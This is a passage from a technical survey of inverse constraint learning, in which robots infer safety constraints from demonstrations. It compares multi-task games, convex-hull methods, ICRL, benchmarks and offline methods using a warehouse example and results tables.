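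Papadopoulos and Vouros assign lower values to undemonstrated behaviour, which discourages the learner from entering unfamiliar states without ruling them out. A classifier estimates which states resemble the demonstrations, and the program limits the value of the others based on the nearest demonstrated state. In four simulated tasks, their policies had lower safety costs than those of two methods that infer constraints explicitly. They acknowledge that the approach still depends on how much the demonstrations cover, and that the classifier may be wrong about states far from the demonstrations.

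### A game over several errands

Demonstrations of more tasks leave fewer places where the learner has to rely on a default. Some rules also hold for every task. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method takes demonstrations of $K$ tasks, each with its own known reward $r^k$, and looks for one cost function $c$ that explains all the demonstrations.

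Kim and colleagues describe the search as a game. One side consists of $K$ learners, each of which tries to earn as much reward as possible on its own task. On the other side, a program chooses the shared constraint so as to penalise the learners as much as possible relative to the experts. With $\pi_E^k$ for the expert on task $k$ and $J$ for expected totals as before, the objective is

$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\; \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K > 0}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ J(\pi_E^k,\, r^k - \lambda^k c) - J(\pi^k,\, r^k - \lambda^k c) \Big]$$

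Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$, while $c$ is the same for all of them. The program plays the game as follows:

1. Keep only the candidate constraints under which every expert has an expected cost of at most zero, and start with any one of them.
2. For each task, train a policy that maximises the known reward without exceeding zero cost under the current constraint.
3. Choose the candidate that gives the highest total cost to all the policies trained so far, relative to the experts, minus a regularising term that keeps the choice stable.
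4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the constraint that performs best on validation data.

Step 1 keeps the side room open. If costs are never negative, any constraint that closes the room gives a positive cost to the worker whose errand led there, so the program discards that constraint. Step 3 uses all the earlier policies because the newest ones already avoid the bay. A program that compared only the newest policies with the workers would find no difference at the bay and might open it again.

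Later papers have adopted this formulation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on the multi-task method, and *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) notes that many constraint-learning algorithms can be seen as solving the same game.

### What the game guarantees

Suppose that new tasks $\tau$ come from the same random source as the recorded ones, that the true constraint $c^*$ is among the candidates, and that the experts obey it on average. The experts do not have to be optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the constraints from the loop yields policies $\pi^\tau$ for which

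$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau, c^*) - J(\pi_E^\tau, c^*)\big] \le \bar\epsilon\, T + 3\epsilon\, T \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau, r^\tau) - J(\pi_E^\tau, r^\tau)\big] \ge -2\epsilon\, T$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a trip. The quantity $\bar\epsilon$ is the program's average regret, meaning how far its choices of constraint fell short of the best single choice in hindsight. It approaches zero as the loop runs. The quantity $\epsilon$ shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

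The proof relies on the program being able to choose the true constraint $c^*$ at any time. If the learners kept breaking $c^*$ more than the experts did, $c^*$ would have separated the two better than the constraints the program chose, since the learners obeyed those, and the regret would be large. A small regret therefore means few violations.

This requires many tasks, on the order of $(2T)^2/\epsilon^2$ if we ignore constants and a logarithm. For the workers' 12-step detour, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 gives 57,600 tasks, and the bound would still permit 3.6 more units of cost per trip than the experts incur. The theorem also concerns an average over errands, so a rare errand that leads past the open shaft could end badly without affecting the average much.

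### How many experts would identify the constraint

Kim and colleagues also work out when demonstrations determine the constraint itself. They treat each policy as a point, given by the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. The policies that use up exactly the permitted cost lie on a flat surface, with the safe policies on one side. Enough points on that surface determine where it is, but an expert supplies one only if it would get more reward without the constraint.

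For example, suppose the warehouse has three exits and a limit on average floor wear. The morning shift makes 25% of its trips through the north door, 25% through the south and 50% through the east. The afternoon shift makes 30%, 10% and 60%. If the limit holds both shifts back, they cause the same average wear, which is possible only if choosing north over east causes three times as much extra wear as choosing south over east. Two shifts are enough to find this ratio because the three shares add up to 100%, so only two of them can vary independently. A night shift with no reason to approach the limit would not help determine the ratio.

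In general, their lemma requires as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. A 5 by 5 grid with eight moves has up to 200 pairs. They call the resulting cost unique up to scaling, but it would fit equally well if the same amount were added to the cost of every action, so the two shifts reveal only differences in wear.

The lemma also requires every expert to take every available action at least occasionally. Workers who obey a ban on entering the bay never enter it, so the lemma applies to budgets such as the wear limit but not to hard constraints with non-negative costs.

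Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems. They argue that a robot needs a correct constraint only where its rewards might lead it. This is a good reason to prefer their guarantee for errands like the recorded ones, but it doesn't help the first time the robot is given a new kind of errand.

### Tests on a simulated robot

Their experiments, published in 2023, used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Experts trained with the true constraint provided the demonstrations, 20 trajectories for each single-task problem. In one problem the robot had to stay on one side of a line, and in the other it had to stay below a speed of 0.75. The learner knew in advance that the constraint was a linear function of position or of speed.

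For comparison, they adapted the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues. With more than 1,000 steps per trip and 30 state variables, they could not feasibly sample the better trajectories evenly. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to search for better policies, and estimated the constraint once rather than repeatedly. The table compares each final policy with the expert.

| Problem and method | Error in the constraint | Reward, relative to the expert | True cost, relative to the expert |
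|---|---|---|---|
| Position, game after 10 rounds | 0.000 | 72 more | 134 less |
| Position, adapted 2018 method | 0.311 | 385 less | 1,958 more |
| Speed, game after 10 rounds | 0.006 | 47 more | 22 more |
| Speed, adapted 2018 method | 0.246 | 28 more | 135 more |

The comparison is weak evidence about the original 2018 method, because the adaptation replaced that method's sampling and exact solver. It does show that repeating rounds helps, since after a single round the game's speed constraint had an error of 0.249, about the same as the adapted method's. With random noise added to the experts' actions, the game no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but it still produced policies that earned more reward than the noisy experts and were as safe.

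One experiment used a maze to test what several tasks add. The robot could pass through the walls at a cost of 1 for each step inside them, and the ten tasks had different goals along the right-hand side. The learner trained without access to the true walls. A neural network trained on one task marked false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. When the network was trained on all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the true walls, and the policies matched the experts' reward and cost after a single round.

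Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks and combined their outputs by averaging or taking the maximum, but neither method worked. This is probably because, when a corridor is used in only one task, the other nine networks mark it as forbidden. Averaging then gives too little weight to the one network with evidence that the corridor is safe, and taking the maximum closes the corridor if any network marks it as forbidden. A shared network is trained on the one safe passage directly, as evidence against a wall.

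Ten tasks were enough here, although the theorem would require many thousands. The goals were spread along one side of the maze, so the experts' routes covered much of the floor. Such coverage matters more than the number of tasks. Ten errands to the same packing bench would give little evidence about whether the side room is allowed.

### Mixing demonstrations instead of inferring a rule

The game needs the reward for every task, which a warehouse may not have. Lindner and colleagues drop this requirement by allowing only behaviour that the demonstrations show to be safe. They summarise each demonstrator $i$ by average feature totals $f(\pi_i)$, such as minutes spent in each part of the building. The method, which they call CoCoRL, treats a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

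$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_{i} w_i\, f(\pi_i),\;\; w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i} w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

Geometrically, this is the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' totals, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

Suppose one team averages 4 minutes per trip in a wet aisle and none on a ramp, another averages 3 minutes on the ramp and none in the aisle, and a third uses neither. The hull is the triangle with these three points as corners, and a policy that averages 2 minutes in the aisle and 1 on the ramp lies inside it. If the hidden cost is a weighted sum of the features, that policy must be safe, because its cost is a weighted average of the teams' costs and cannot exceed the limit if none of theirs does.

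A policy with 3 minutes in the aisle and 2 on the ramp lies outside the triangle. It would be safe if the rules set separate limits of 4 minutes in the aisle and 3 on the ramp. But it would be unsafe if the rule counted 3 points for each minute in the aisle and 4 for each minute on the ramp, with a limit of 12 points. All three teams obey this second rule, while the new policy scores 17. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the hull, some set of rewards and constraints fits the demonstrations perfectly and makes that policy unsafe. Without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe.

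The hull can also be written as a list of linear limits on the feature totals, so a robot given a new task can use a standard method for constrained planning.

The learner estimates the totals from a finite number of recordings, so its estimates contain some error. Under their bound, with ten demonstrators, two features, one constraint and a discount factor of 0.9, the learner needs about 5,300 recordings from each demonstrator to be 95% sure that no limit is exceeded by more than 0.1. This error matters only for budgets. If the constraint is a prohibition and every recorded trip obeys it, the averages have zero cost however few trips there are.

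### When the safe set is large enough

Safe demonstrations are enough to keep the learner safe, but it also needs varied ones to do well on new tasks. Under linear rewards, the best permitted policy lies at a corner of the true safe set. If the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards come from the same distribution as the new ones, the demonstrations will eventually include every corner that matters. A learner restricted to the convex hull of the demonstrations will then earn as much reward as one that knows the constraints.

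Lindner and colleagues bound the number of demonstrators needed. For a 95% chance that a new errand loses no reward, the bound is about 1,060 if the true safe set has 10 corners and 15,200 if it has 100. They prove a similar bound for demonstrators who are only noisily efficient, but it is far too loose to use. With 10 corners, two features, $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 2.6 billion.

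The experiments needed far fewer. On the grids where the IRL learners broke the constraints, the convex method was consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. An idealised imitation baseline, which stored the demonstrators' exact policies and picked the best one for the new reward, matched the convex method exactly, even with new goals. But the baseline became unsafe when the grid changed from having 20% of moves go astray to having no random moves, because the stored policies then visited different cells. The convex method planned again under the new conditions.

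The driving test rewarded going straight after demonstrations that showed only turns. The convex method was safe and performed well with about 200 demonstrations, while imitation did much worse because it had no policy for going straight. Lindner and colleagues also trained the learner among cautious drivers and tested it among aggressive ones, where only the convex method remained safe. When the planner found no policy within the hull, which happened mostly when the hull was small, a default controller stopped the car before the intersection. Some of the safety in these results therefore comes from the car stopping.

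### Whether mixing can produce anything new

Kim and colleagues object that this method makes the learner replay what experts have already done, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The grid results support this objection. The grid's features count how often the agent takes each action in each cell, so no mixture of recorded trips can enter a cell that all of them avoided. With a linear reward, the best mixture is also just one of the recorded policies, which is why imitation did equally well. In the warehouse, the method would never send a robot to the side room before a worker had gone there.

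The objection is weaker for the driving test. Features such as speed, heading and unsafe events describe a trip without fixing its exact path, so a trip straight ahead can resemble a mixture of turns, even if nobody drove that mixture. But the safety guarantee then depends on the choice of features. If a designer described warehouse trips only by length and number of turns, a route through the bay could match a permitted route on both, and the method would accept it.

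Kim and colleagues can permit more behavior because they assume known rewards and a restricted list of candidate constraints. Lindner and colleagues assume neither, and they prove that going beyond the hull requires some extra assumption. A designer who trusts the list of candidate constraints should use it. If the list is a guess, the convex method is safer because its mistakes leave errands undone rather than permit something dangerous, provided the features capture whatever makes a place dangerous.

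### Demonstrators with different aims

Both methods need to know which recordings belong together, either by task or by demonstrator. A camera in the warehouse might record some people who like the quiet aisle and others who like the sunny one, without identifying anyone. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn the preferences and the shared prohibitions from such a mixture in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*.

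The designer specifies the number of groups. The program estimates the probability that each trip came from each group, then adjusts each group's preferences to fit its likely trips. Next, as in Scobee and Sastry's method, it forbids the unvisited state whose exclusion most increases the likelihood of all the recordings. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

One test used a 6 by 6 grid with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten trajectories came from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, shuffled together without labels. The program identified the water as forbidden and recovered both preferences. It also marked several harmless cells as forbidden, because neither agent had gone there. Having two kinds of demonstrator did not prevent this error, since both travelled from the same start to the same goal.

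On a 5 by 5 grid, the constraints learned by Shah and colleagues' program had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods designed for demonstrators with a single aim. Most of this advantage must come from something other than modelling the groups separately, possibly from learning the reward instead of relying on one supplied in advance. In a further test over 50 runs, the program's average error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, and the results varied between runs by more than 0.03. About one in seven of the states it marked as forbidden was harmless with one group, and about one in eight with two.

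The learned preferences also gave water a negative weight, so the program accounted for the avoidance of water twice, as a preference and as a prohibition. This does no harm on this grid, but if a designer reused the learned preferences where water was permitted, the robot would still avoid it.

### Choosing what to observe next

If coverage is the problem, a learner can improve it by choosing where to gather more evidence. In their paper on efficient exploration, Yue and colleagues study a learner that must visit a state to learn about it. There, it sees what the expert would do and where an action leads. The learner keeps an upper bound on the error in each estimated cost, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits.

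Their simpler strategy, called BEAR, uses this limit as a reward, so the learner explores where its uncertainty is greatest. The other, PCSE, considers only policies that could still be the best, so it avoids exploring parts of the environment that no sensible plan would reach. In four simulated grids where 5% of moves were random, they compared both with four standard exploration strategies. PCSE needed the fewest samples and reached similar final performance.

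PCSE favours places that offer extra reward, which is where unknown constraints are most likely to be. It also lets the explorer exceed the permitted cost by a margin that shrinks as the estimates improve. Exploring this way is efficient in a simulator, but a real robot would have to walk on the bay to test it.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this risk in their December 2025 paper by having the demonstrator make the trips. Their program draws plausible boundaries from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. It then requests trips likely to touch the boundary where its estimate is least certain. To choose a start and a goal, it moves slightly from the uncertain point into the area it estimates is forbidden, then searches in both directions along the boundary until it reaches places that are probably safe. For a boundary that curves inwards,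 it searches across the boundary instead. Because the boundary's shape is uncertain, it requests both trips.

For three obstacles in a simulation of a wheeled vehicle, the program classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% with randomly chosen errands. For a simulated quadcopter, it classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% with random errands. Most of the errors with random errands were near the edges of the obstacles, where a robot trying to save time is most likely to travel.

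The program requests trips whose starts and goals each have at least a 55% probability of being safe, but the minimum is 30% for one of the four endpoints it calculates from each boundary. In a warehouse, some requested trips could therefore start or end inside the bay. A worker would refuse them, and the refusal would reveal more about the bay than most completed trips do, but the method learns only from completed trips.

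## Learning constraints in continuous environments

The warehouse floor has a finite number of squares, so a program can test each one as a possible constraint and add up the probabilities of the routes that cross it. The possible constraints on a car or a walking robot can't be listed this way, because its position, speed and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues adapted the likelihood rule to such machines by replacing the list of candidate constraints with a neural network and the sum over all routes with trips sampled from a trained policy.

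### A network that scores every step

The network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to 0. This product replaces the yes-or-no indicator in the maximum-entropy formula. The likelihood of the demonstrations then rises fastest when the weights move in the direction

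$$\underset{\text{demonstrations}}{\text{average}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] \;-\; \underset{\text{trips by } \pi_\theta}{\text{average}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that a noisily efficient demonstrator would follow under the current scores. The first term raises the scores of steps that the demonstrators took. The second lowers the scores of steps that the policy takes. Where the two go equally often, the terms cancel.

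The training loop alternates between the policy and the network:

1. Train a policy to earn as much known reward as possible while keeping the average of $1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)$ below a small budget.
2. Sample trips from that policy.
3. Move the network's weights in the direction given by the formula.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

In the warehouse, the first policy minimizes only travel time, so it crosses the bay. The scores of the dock and the bench hardly change because they appear in both the workers' trips and the policy's, but the scores of the bay's squares fall because they appear only in the policy's trips. The lower scores penalize crossing, so the next policy takes the detour. Its trips match the workers', so the two terms balance and learning stops.

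The formula requires trips from a maximum-entropy policy, and Anwar and colleagues prove that step 1 produces one if the objective includes a bonus for randomness of size $1/\beta$. The settings listed for their experiments set this bonus to zero, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. In effect, the experiments assume that the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser, which is much more reasonable for a well-trained agent than for a warehouse worker.

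Three additions stabilize the loop. The first is a size penalty, which subtracts a multiple of $1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)$ from the objective for every demonstrated and sampled trajectory, so that scores stay near 1 unless the data support lower ones. The penalty applies only to places that the demonstrators or the policy visit, so the score of a side room that neither enters depends on how the network extrapolates.

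Training a new policy after every small change to the network would be very slow, so the second addition lets the program make up to ten changes with trips from the same policy. Those trips are soon out of date, so the program weights each step by its new score divided by its old one. If the score of a bay square has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, a step onto it counts only a quarter as much, because an up-to-date policy would rarely take it. These *importance weights* become unreliable once the scores have changed a lot. The third addition therefore estimates how far the old policy is from the one the new scores imply, and when the gap passes a threshold, the program stops making changes early and trains a new policy. On a simulated running robot, Anwar and colleagues switched off the weights and the early stopping, separately and together, and concluded that the method needs both.

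### The first tests

One of the 2021 tests involved no hazard. An agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a tile with a dollar sign. The designers wanted it to circle the track clockwise, but an agent that maximized only points stepped back and forth on one tile. From a single 200-step demonstration of the intended behavior, an agent trained with the method learned to circle the track too, which required a constraint that amounts to a rule against moving the wrong way.

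The other tests used two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose state takes 113 numbers to describe. Both earned reward for distance covered in any direction and could move backwards more easily, so the experimenters placed a forbidden region behind them. The learner received 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant and reached the experts' level on both. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the experts' trips from the policy's did much worse.

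A third method did as well as ICRL on these tasks. It adds $\log \zeta$ to the reward, as in imitation learning, instead of solving a constrained problem. The two methods performed differently only when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned scores to robots with different bodies or rewards.

Simulated agents that obeyed the true constraint produced all of these demonstrations. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the experimenters know what the true constraint is, but it also guarantees most of the assumptions behind the inference, namely that the demonstrator pursues exactly the learner's reward, has the same body, and never breaks the constraint.

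### Breaking the constraint in order to learn it

The loop trains a policy repeatedly, and each round of training includes a search for the multiplier that enforces the current constraint. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) report that a single run of such a method took 2 to 4 hours on simulated robots and 10 to 12 hours on driving tasks, using a graphics processor.

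Safety is a more serious problem than speed. The network learns that the bay is forbidden because the policy goes there and the workers don't. Until the policy has gone there, the second term of the formula can't lower the network's output for the bay. This does no harm in a simulator, but if the robot trains in the real building and the bay's floor is weak, its first batch of trips will take it over that floor. Anwar and colleagues suggested extending the method to learn from stored records alone, for settings such as industrial plants where even a simulator is hard to build.

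### A common benchmark

Before 2022, each research group tested its method on tasks it had designed itself. Liu and Luo's group built a shared set of tasks. They reasoned that recordings of human drivers can't be used to evaluate a learned constraint, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the drivers obey. Instead, they added known rules to existing simulations, trained expert agents under those rules, and discarded any expert trajectory that broke one.

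Five tasks use simulated robots with a forbidden region. In four, the robot earns reward for distance, and the forbidden region lies in the direction it moves in most easily. In the fifth, a cart balances a pole and earns ten times as much reward per step on the left as on the right, but must not go too far left.

In the other two tasks, the agent drives on a motorway. Liu and colleagues divided drone recordings of German motorways into 3,041 scenes. In each scene the agent drives one car, and the other cars repeat what their human drivers did. The rule is a top speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) in one task and a gap of at least 20 metres in the other. The demonstrator is again an agent trained on the rule, so the human drivers supply only the traffic.

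The benchmark uses these limits because the agents could learn to respect them. With a limit of 35 metres per second, many scenes started with the car already above it. The recommended two-second gap would be 60 metres at the average speed of about 30 metres per second, but an agent that knew the 60-metre rule kept driving off the road to obey it. The benchmark's 20-metre gap is two thirds of a second at that speed. It therefore tests whether a method can recover a threshold, though the threshold is well short of the recommended distance.

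Liu and colleagues compared their own method, VICRL, with three others. MECL is the 2021 method of Anwar and colleagues, BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's trips from the policy's, and GACL adds $\log \zeta$ to the reward. VICRL replaces each single score with a Beta distribution over possible scores and trains the policy to satisfy constraints sampled from that distribution. Each cell in the table below gives the share of trips that broke the rule, followed by the average reward collected before any violation.

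| Task and rule | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, position at least −3 | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant, position at least −3 | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum, position at least −0.015 | 100%; 0.9 | 58%; 5.7 | 73%; 1.0 | 39%; 6.6 |
| Walker, position at least −3 | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer, position at most 0.5 | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
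| Motorway, speed at most 40 m/s | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
| Motorway, gap at least 20 m | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

VICRL did best overall, but no method was best on every task. MECL broke the rule on at least 19% of trips in six of the seven tasks. On the pendulum task, no method averaged as many as 10 points, which a cart could earn by balancing on the right for a full 100-step episode without going near the limit. GACL had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, but its car left the road far more often than the others. When Liu and colleagues combined the speed and gap rules in a single task, the violation rates stayed about the same and the rewards fell sharply.

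These are weak results for such favourable conditions. The experts pursued the known reward, and in the robot and motorway tasks they learned with the same constrained training algorithm that three of the four methods use internally. The only premise Liu and colleagues don't guarantee is that the experts are optimal, and on some easier tasks the learners did outperform them.

The inferred constraints could be inspected directly on a 7 by 7 grid. Most methods produced policies that matched the expert's well, but in most cases the learned constraint forbade more cells than the true one. The penalty on large constraints in MECL and VICRL made little difference.

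### Faulty demonstrations and random transitions

Real demonstrators sometimes break the rules, so Liu and colleagues inserted random actions while recording the experts, producing datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. On HalfCheetah, the learned policies broke the rule more often and received less reward as this share grew. GACL and BC2L degraded most. MECL degraded least, although its performance also dropped considerably at 80%. A network with graded scores can tolerate some violations, unlike the exact likelihood rule.

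They also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods handled the two smaller noise levels but not the largest, which was a hundred times the smallest. A moderate amount of noise lowered the violation rates of MECL and BC2L because it led them to infer stricter constraints. These lower rates are weak evidence that the inferred constraints were more accurate, since a learner that forbids too much will also have a low violation rate.

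### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Offline methods avoid the dangerous trial and error by learning only from data already collected. The first for this problem was ICSDICE, introduced by Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. It describes behaviour by the share of time spent on each state and action, and looks for *superior distributions*, which would earn more reward than the expert does. As the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues explains, every superior distribution must include at least one state and action that breaks the constraint. This applies the earlier argument from better plans to long-run averages instead of single trips.

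ICSDICE finds these distributions by reweighting recorded steps. Suppose the warehouse has a log of ordinary traffic as well as the workers' careful trips, and a few temporary staff in the log cut through the bay. By giving more weight to the temporary staff's steps, the program can construct a pattern of movement faster than the workers'. Since the workers don't move this way, something in the bay must be forbidden. Quan and colleagues also encourage the learned constraint to be sparse so that it will transfer better to other settings. They report that ICSDICE recovered constraints more accurately than the alternatives they tested, in experiments where a computed policy generated the expert data.

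However, the log has to include the temporary staff's trips, because if nobody ever entered the bay, no weighting of the records can produce a trip through it. ICSDICE therefore uses a second dataset, collected from policies that may break the constraint. Zhang and colleagues object that such data can be difficult or unsafe to gather on real machines. A designer who already has accident records or logs of careless past traffic could use them without further risk.

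### Learning from safe demonstrations only

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), the October 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the unsafe recordings with imagined ones, the altered stretches of safe demonstrations that a learned model predicts would earn more. A neural network $\hat{c}(x,u)$ then learns the constraint, with positive values meaning forbidden. The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}} + \alpha_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}}$$

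The second part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}}$, uses these altered stretches. For each one the program averages $\hat{c}$ over the steps and charges $\max(m - \text{average},\, 0)^2$, so the loss disappears once the average exceeds a positive margin $m$. The first part covers the demonstrations. For each recorded step it adds four terms:

- the squared imbalance between the pull of the reward and the push of the constraint and the dynamics, which the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions require to be zero;
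- a charge if $\hat{c}$ is positive, because a demonstrated step must be allowed;
- a charge if the multiplier is large at a step that lies away from the boundary;
- a small charge on the size of $\hat{c}$, which stops the network from placing every recorded step deep inside the permitted region.

The exact KKT conditions treat the multiplier as an unknown to solve for and link each time step to the next. CF-KKT instead computes the multiplier from the network's own output, so that it is near zero where $\hat{c}$ is very negative and grows as $\hat{c}$ approaches zero, and it treats each step separately. Zhang and colleagues tried the linked version, but its loss became infinite or undefined on two robot tasks and the rewards collapsed on the others. CF-KKT therefore uses the form of the KKT conditions but lacks the guarantees that come with solving them.

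When the designer already knows the form of the constraint, the network is unnecessary. The program can solve for the unknown number directly, using the learned dynamics and one demonstration. For HalfCheetah, whose limit is −3, this gave −2.98, and for a simulated quadcopter it found the limit exactly. For Ant, whose limit is also −3, it gave −2.05, which is too cautious because it forbids some permitted positions. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less well. ICSDICE, with the same form of constraint and extra data, estimated Ant's limit at −3.99, which would have let the robot almost a full unit into the forbidden region. Its estimate for HalfCheetah was too cautious, at −1.23.

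The neural version recovered the shapes of forbidden regions in four mazes more accurately than ICSDICE did. Zhang and colleagues then planned routes around the regions each method had marked and measured the share of time those routes spent in places that were actually forbidden.

| Maze | Planner given the true constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
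| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

The second column is not zero because the controller that follows the planned route sometimes clips a corner. Some of CF-KKT's violations must have the same cause.

On five simulated robots, the CF-KKT constraint learner received 50,000 steps of expert data, while the rival methods also received 200,000 steps from other policies that might break the constraint. Policies that used CF-KKT's constraint spent between 34.6% and 96.8% less time in violation than those that used ICSDICE's. On one Ant task, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand, while the reward dropped by about a tenth. On two of the five tasks, the policies had higher average rewards as well as fewer violations. On a walking robot, an offline imitation method had fewer violations than CF-KKT but much lower rewards.

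All these tests used demonstrations from computed experts. This matters more for CF-KKT than for the 2021 method, because CF-KKT can wrongly classify the correction of a clumsy step as prohibited, and near-optimal experts take few clumsy steps. The learned dynamics add further uncertainty. The model is trained only on permitted behaviour, so its predictions are least reliable at the edge of the forbidden region and beyond, where the method relies on them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the learned model. They also list as limitations that the loss weights must be tuned for each task and that the reward must be known and differentiable.

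### Safe values without an explicit constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros, whose method SafeQIL appeared in February 2026, do not try to infer the constraint. They object that earlier methods score a whole trajectory as the product of its step scores, so small doubts about many steps compound. If each of 1,000 steps scores 0.999, the trajectory scores only 0.37. An agent that judges whole trajectories this way may become extremely cautious, and it gets no credit for returning to safety after one bad step.

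SafeQIL instead works with the value $Q$ of each action in each state. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent learns from the ordinary task reward where $\phi$ is high and mostly from a penalty of $\log \phi(s)$ where it is low. The penalty is −0.7 at a probability of 50% and −4.6 at 1%. In the warehouse, the middle of the bay would otherwise have a high value because it is close to the bench. SafeQIL limits that value based on the nearest demonstrated state, so it can be no higher than the value of the closest square on the workers' route. Actions that lead back to demonstrated states keep a high value.

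The method produces a policy but no map of forbidden places, so a designer cannot inspect the learned constraint or use it in another planner. It also learns partly by acting in the environment, so it can break the constraint during training, as the 2021 method does.

Unlike the other experiments in this section, these used demonstrations from people, who steered with a keyboard and recorded 40 trips for each of four simulated tasks. Each cell in the table gives the safety cost, where lower is better, and then the reward. The imitation method learns to imitate the demonstrations without using the task reward.

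| Task | Human demonstrators | Agent that ignores the constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0; 11.4 | 49; 27.5 | 34; 5.3 | 63; 21.9 | 45; 7.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 0; 24.3 | 392; 58.8 | 29; 27.1 | 5; 26.3 | 34; 11.9 |
| Press buttons | 0; 14.1 | 299; 19.5 | 70; −3.8 | 35; −14.1 | 98; 0.1 |
| Push an object | 0; 7.5 | 245; 1.5 | 57; −0.6 | 56; −9.1 | 88; 0.8 |

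SafeQIL had a lower cost than the 2021 ICRL method on every task, with both ICRL settings that Papadopoulos and Vouros tried. It had a lower cost than VICRL only on the first task. They prefer SafeQIL on the button and pushing tasks because VICRL's rewards collapsed there, although SafeQIL's rewards were also negative and far below those of the human demonstrators. On the pushing task, they judged plain imitation the best compromise between cost and reward. Results varied widely across the three runs of each method. For example, SafeQIL's cost of 70 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

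All the methods were tuned to improve the balance between reward and true safety cost. A designer who doesn't know the constraint can't compute that cost, so the reported results are probably better than the same methods would achieve in practice.

The human demonstrators had no safety cost on any task, and no learning method matched them. These tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from using human demonstrators. The pushing task does show one way people can depart from the assumptions. The agent that ignored the constraint earned 1.5 points there, while the humans who respected it earned 7.5. Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from reward that the demonstrators gave up, and a learner that cannot do the task as well as they do will find little of it.

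## Whether a learned constraint describes the hazard or a margin around it

A rule about which squares to avoid has been enough so far because a worker on foot can stop within a step, but a loaded cart needs more room. Suppose a motorised cart drives down a narrow aisle that ends at the storage bay, with no space to turn, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of $v$ it stops after $v^2/4$ metres, so it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second and 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. If it is moving at 4 metres per second with 3 metres left, it is still on sound floor, but the driver can no longer keep it out of the bay.

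Control theorists distinguish the *failure set* from the *backward reachable tube*. The failure set contains the states where the failure has already happened, which here means every position inside the bay. The tube contains the failure set and every state from which no action can prevent the failure, which in the aisle means every combination of distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d < v^2/4$. A careful driver stays out of both sets, so neither appears in the recordings, and a learner may forbid the whole tube.

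### Why recordings cannot separate the two

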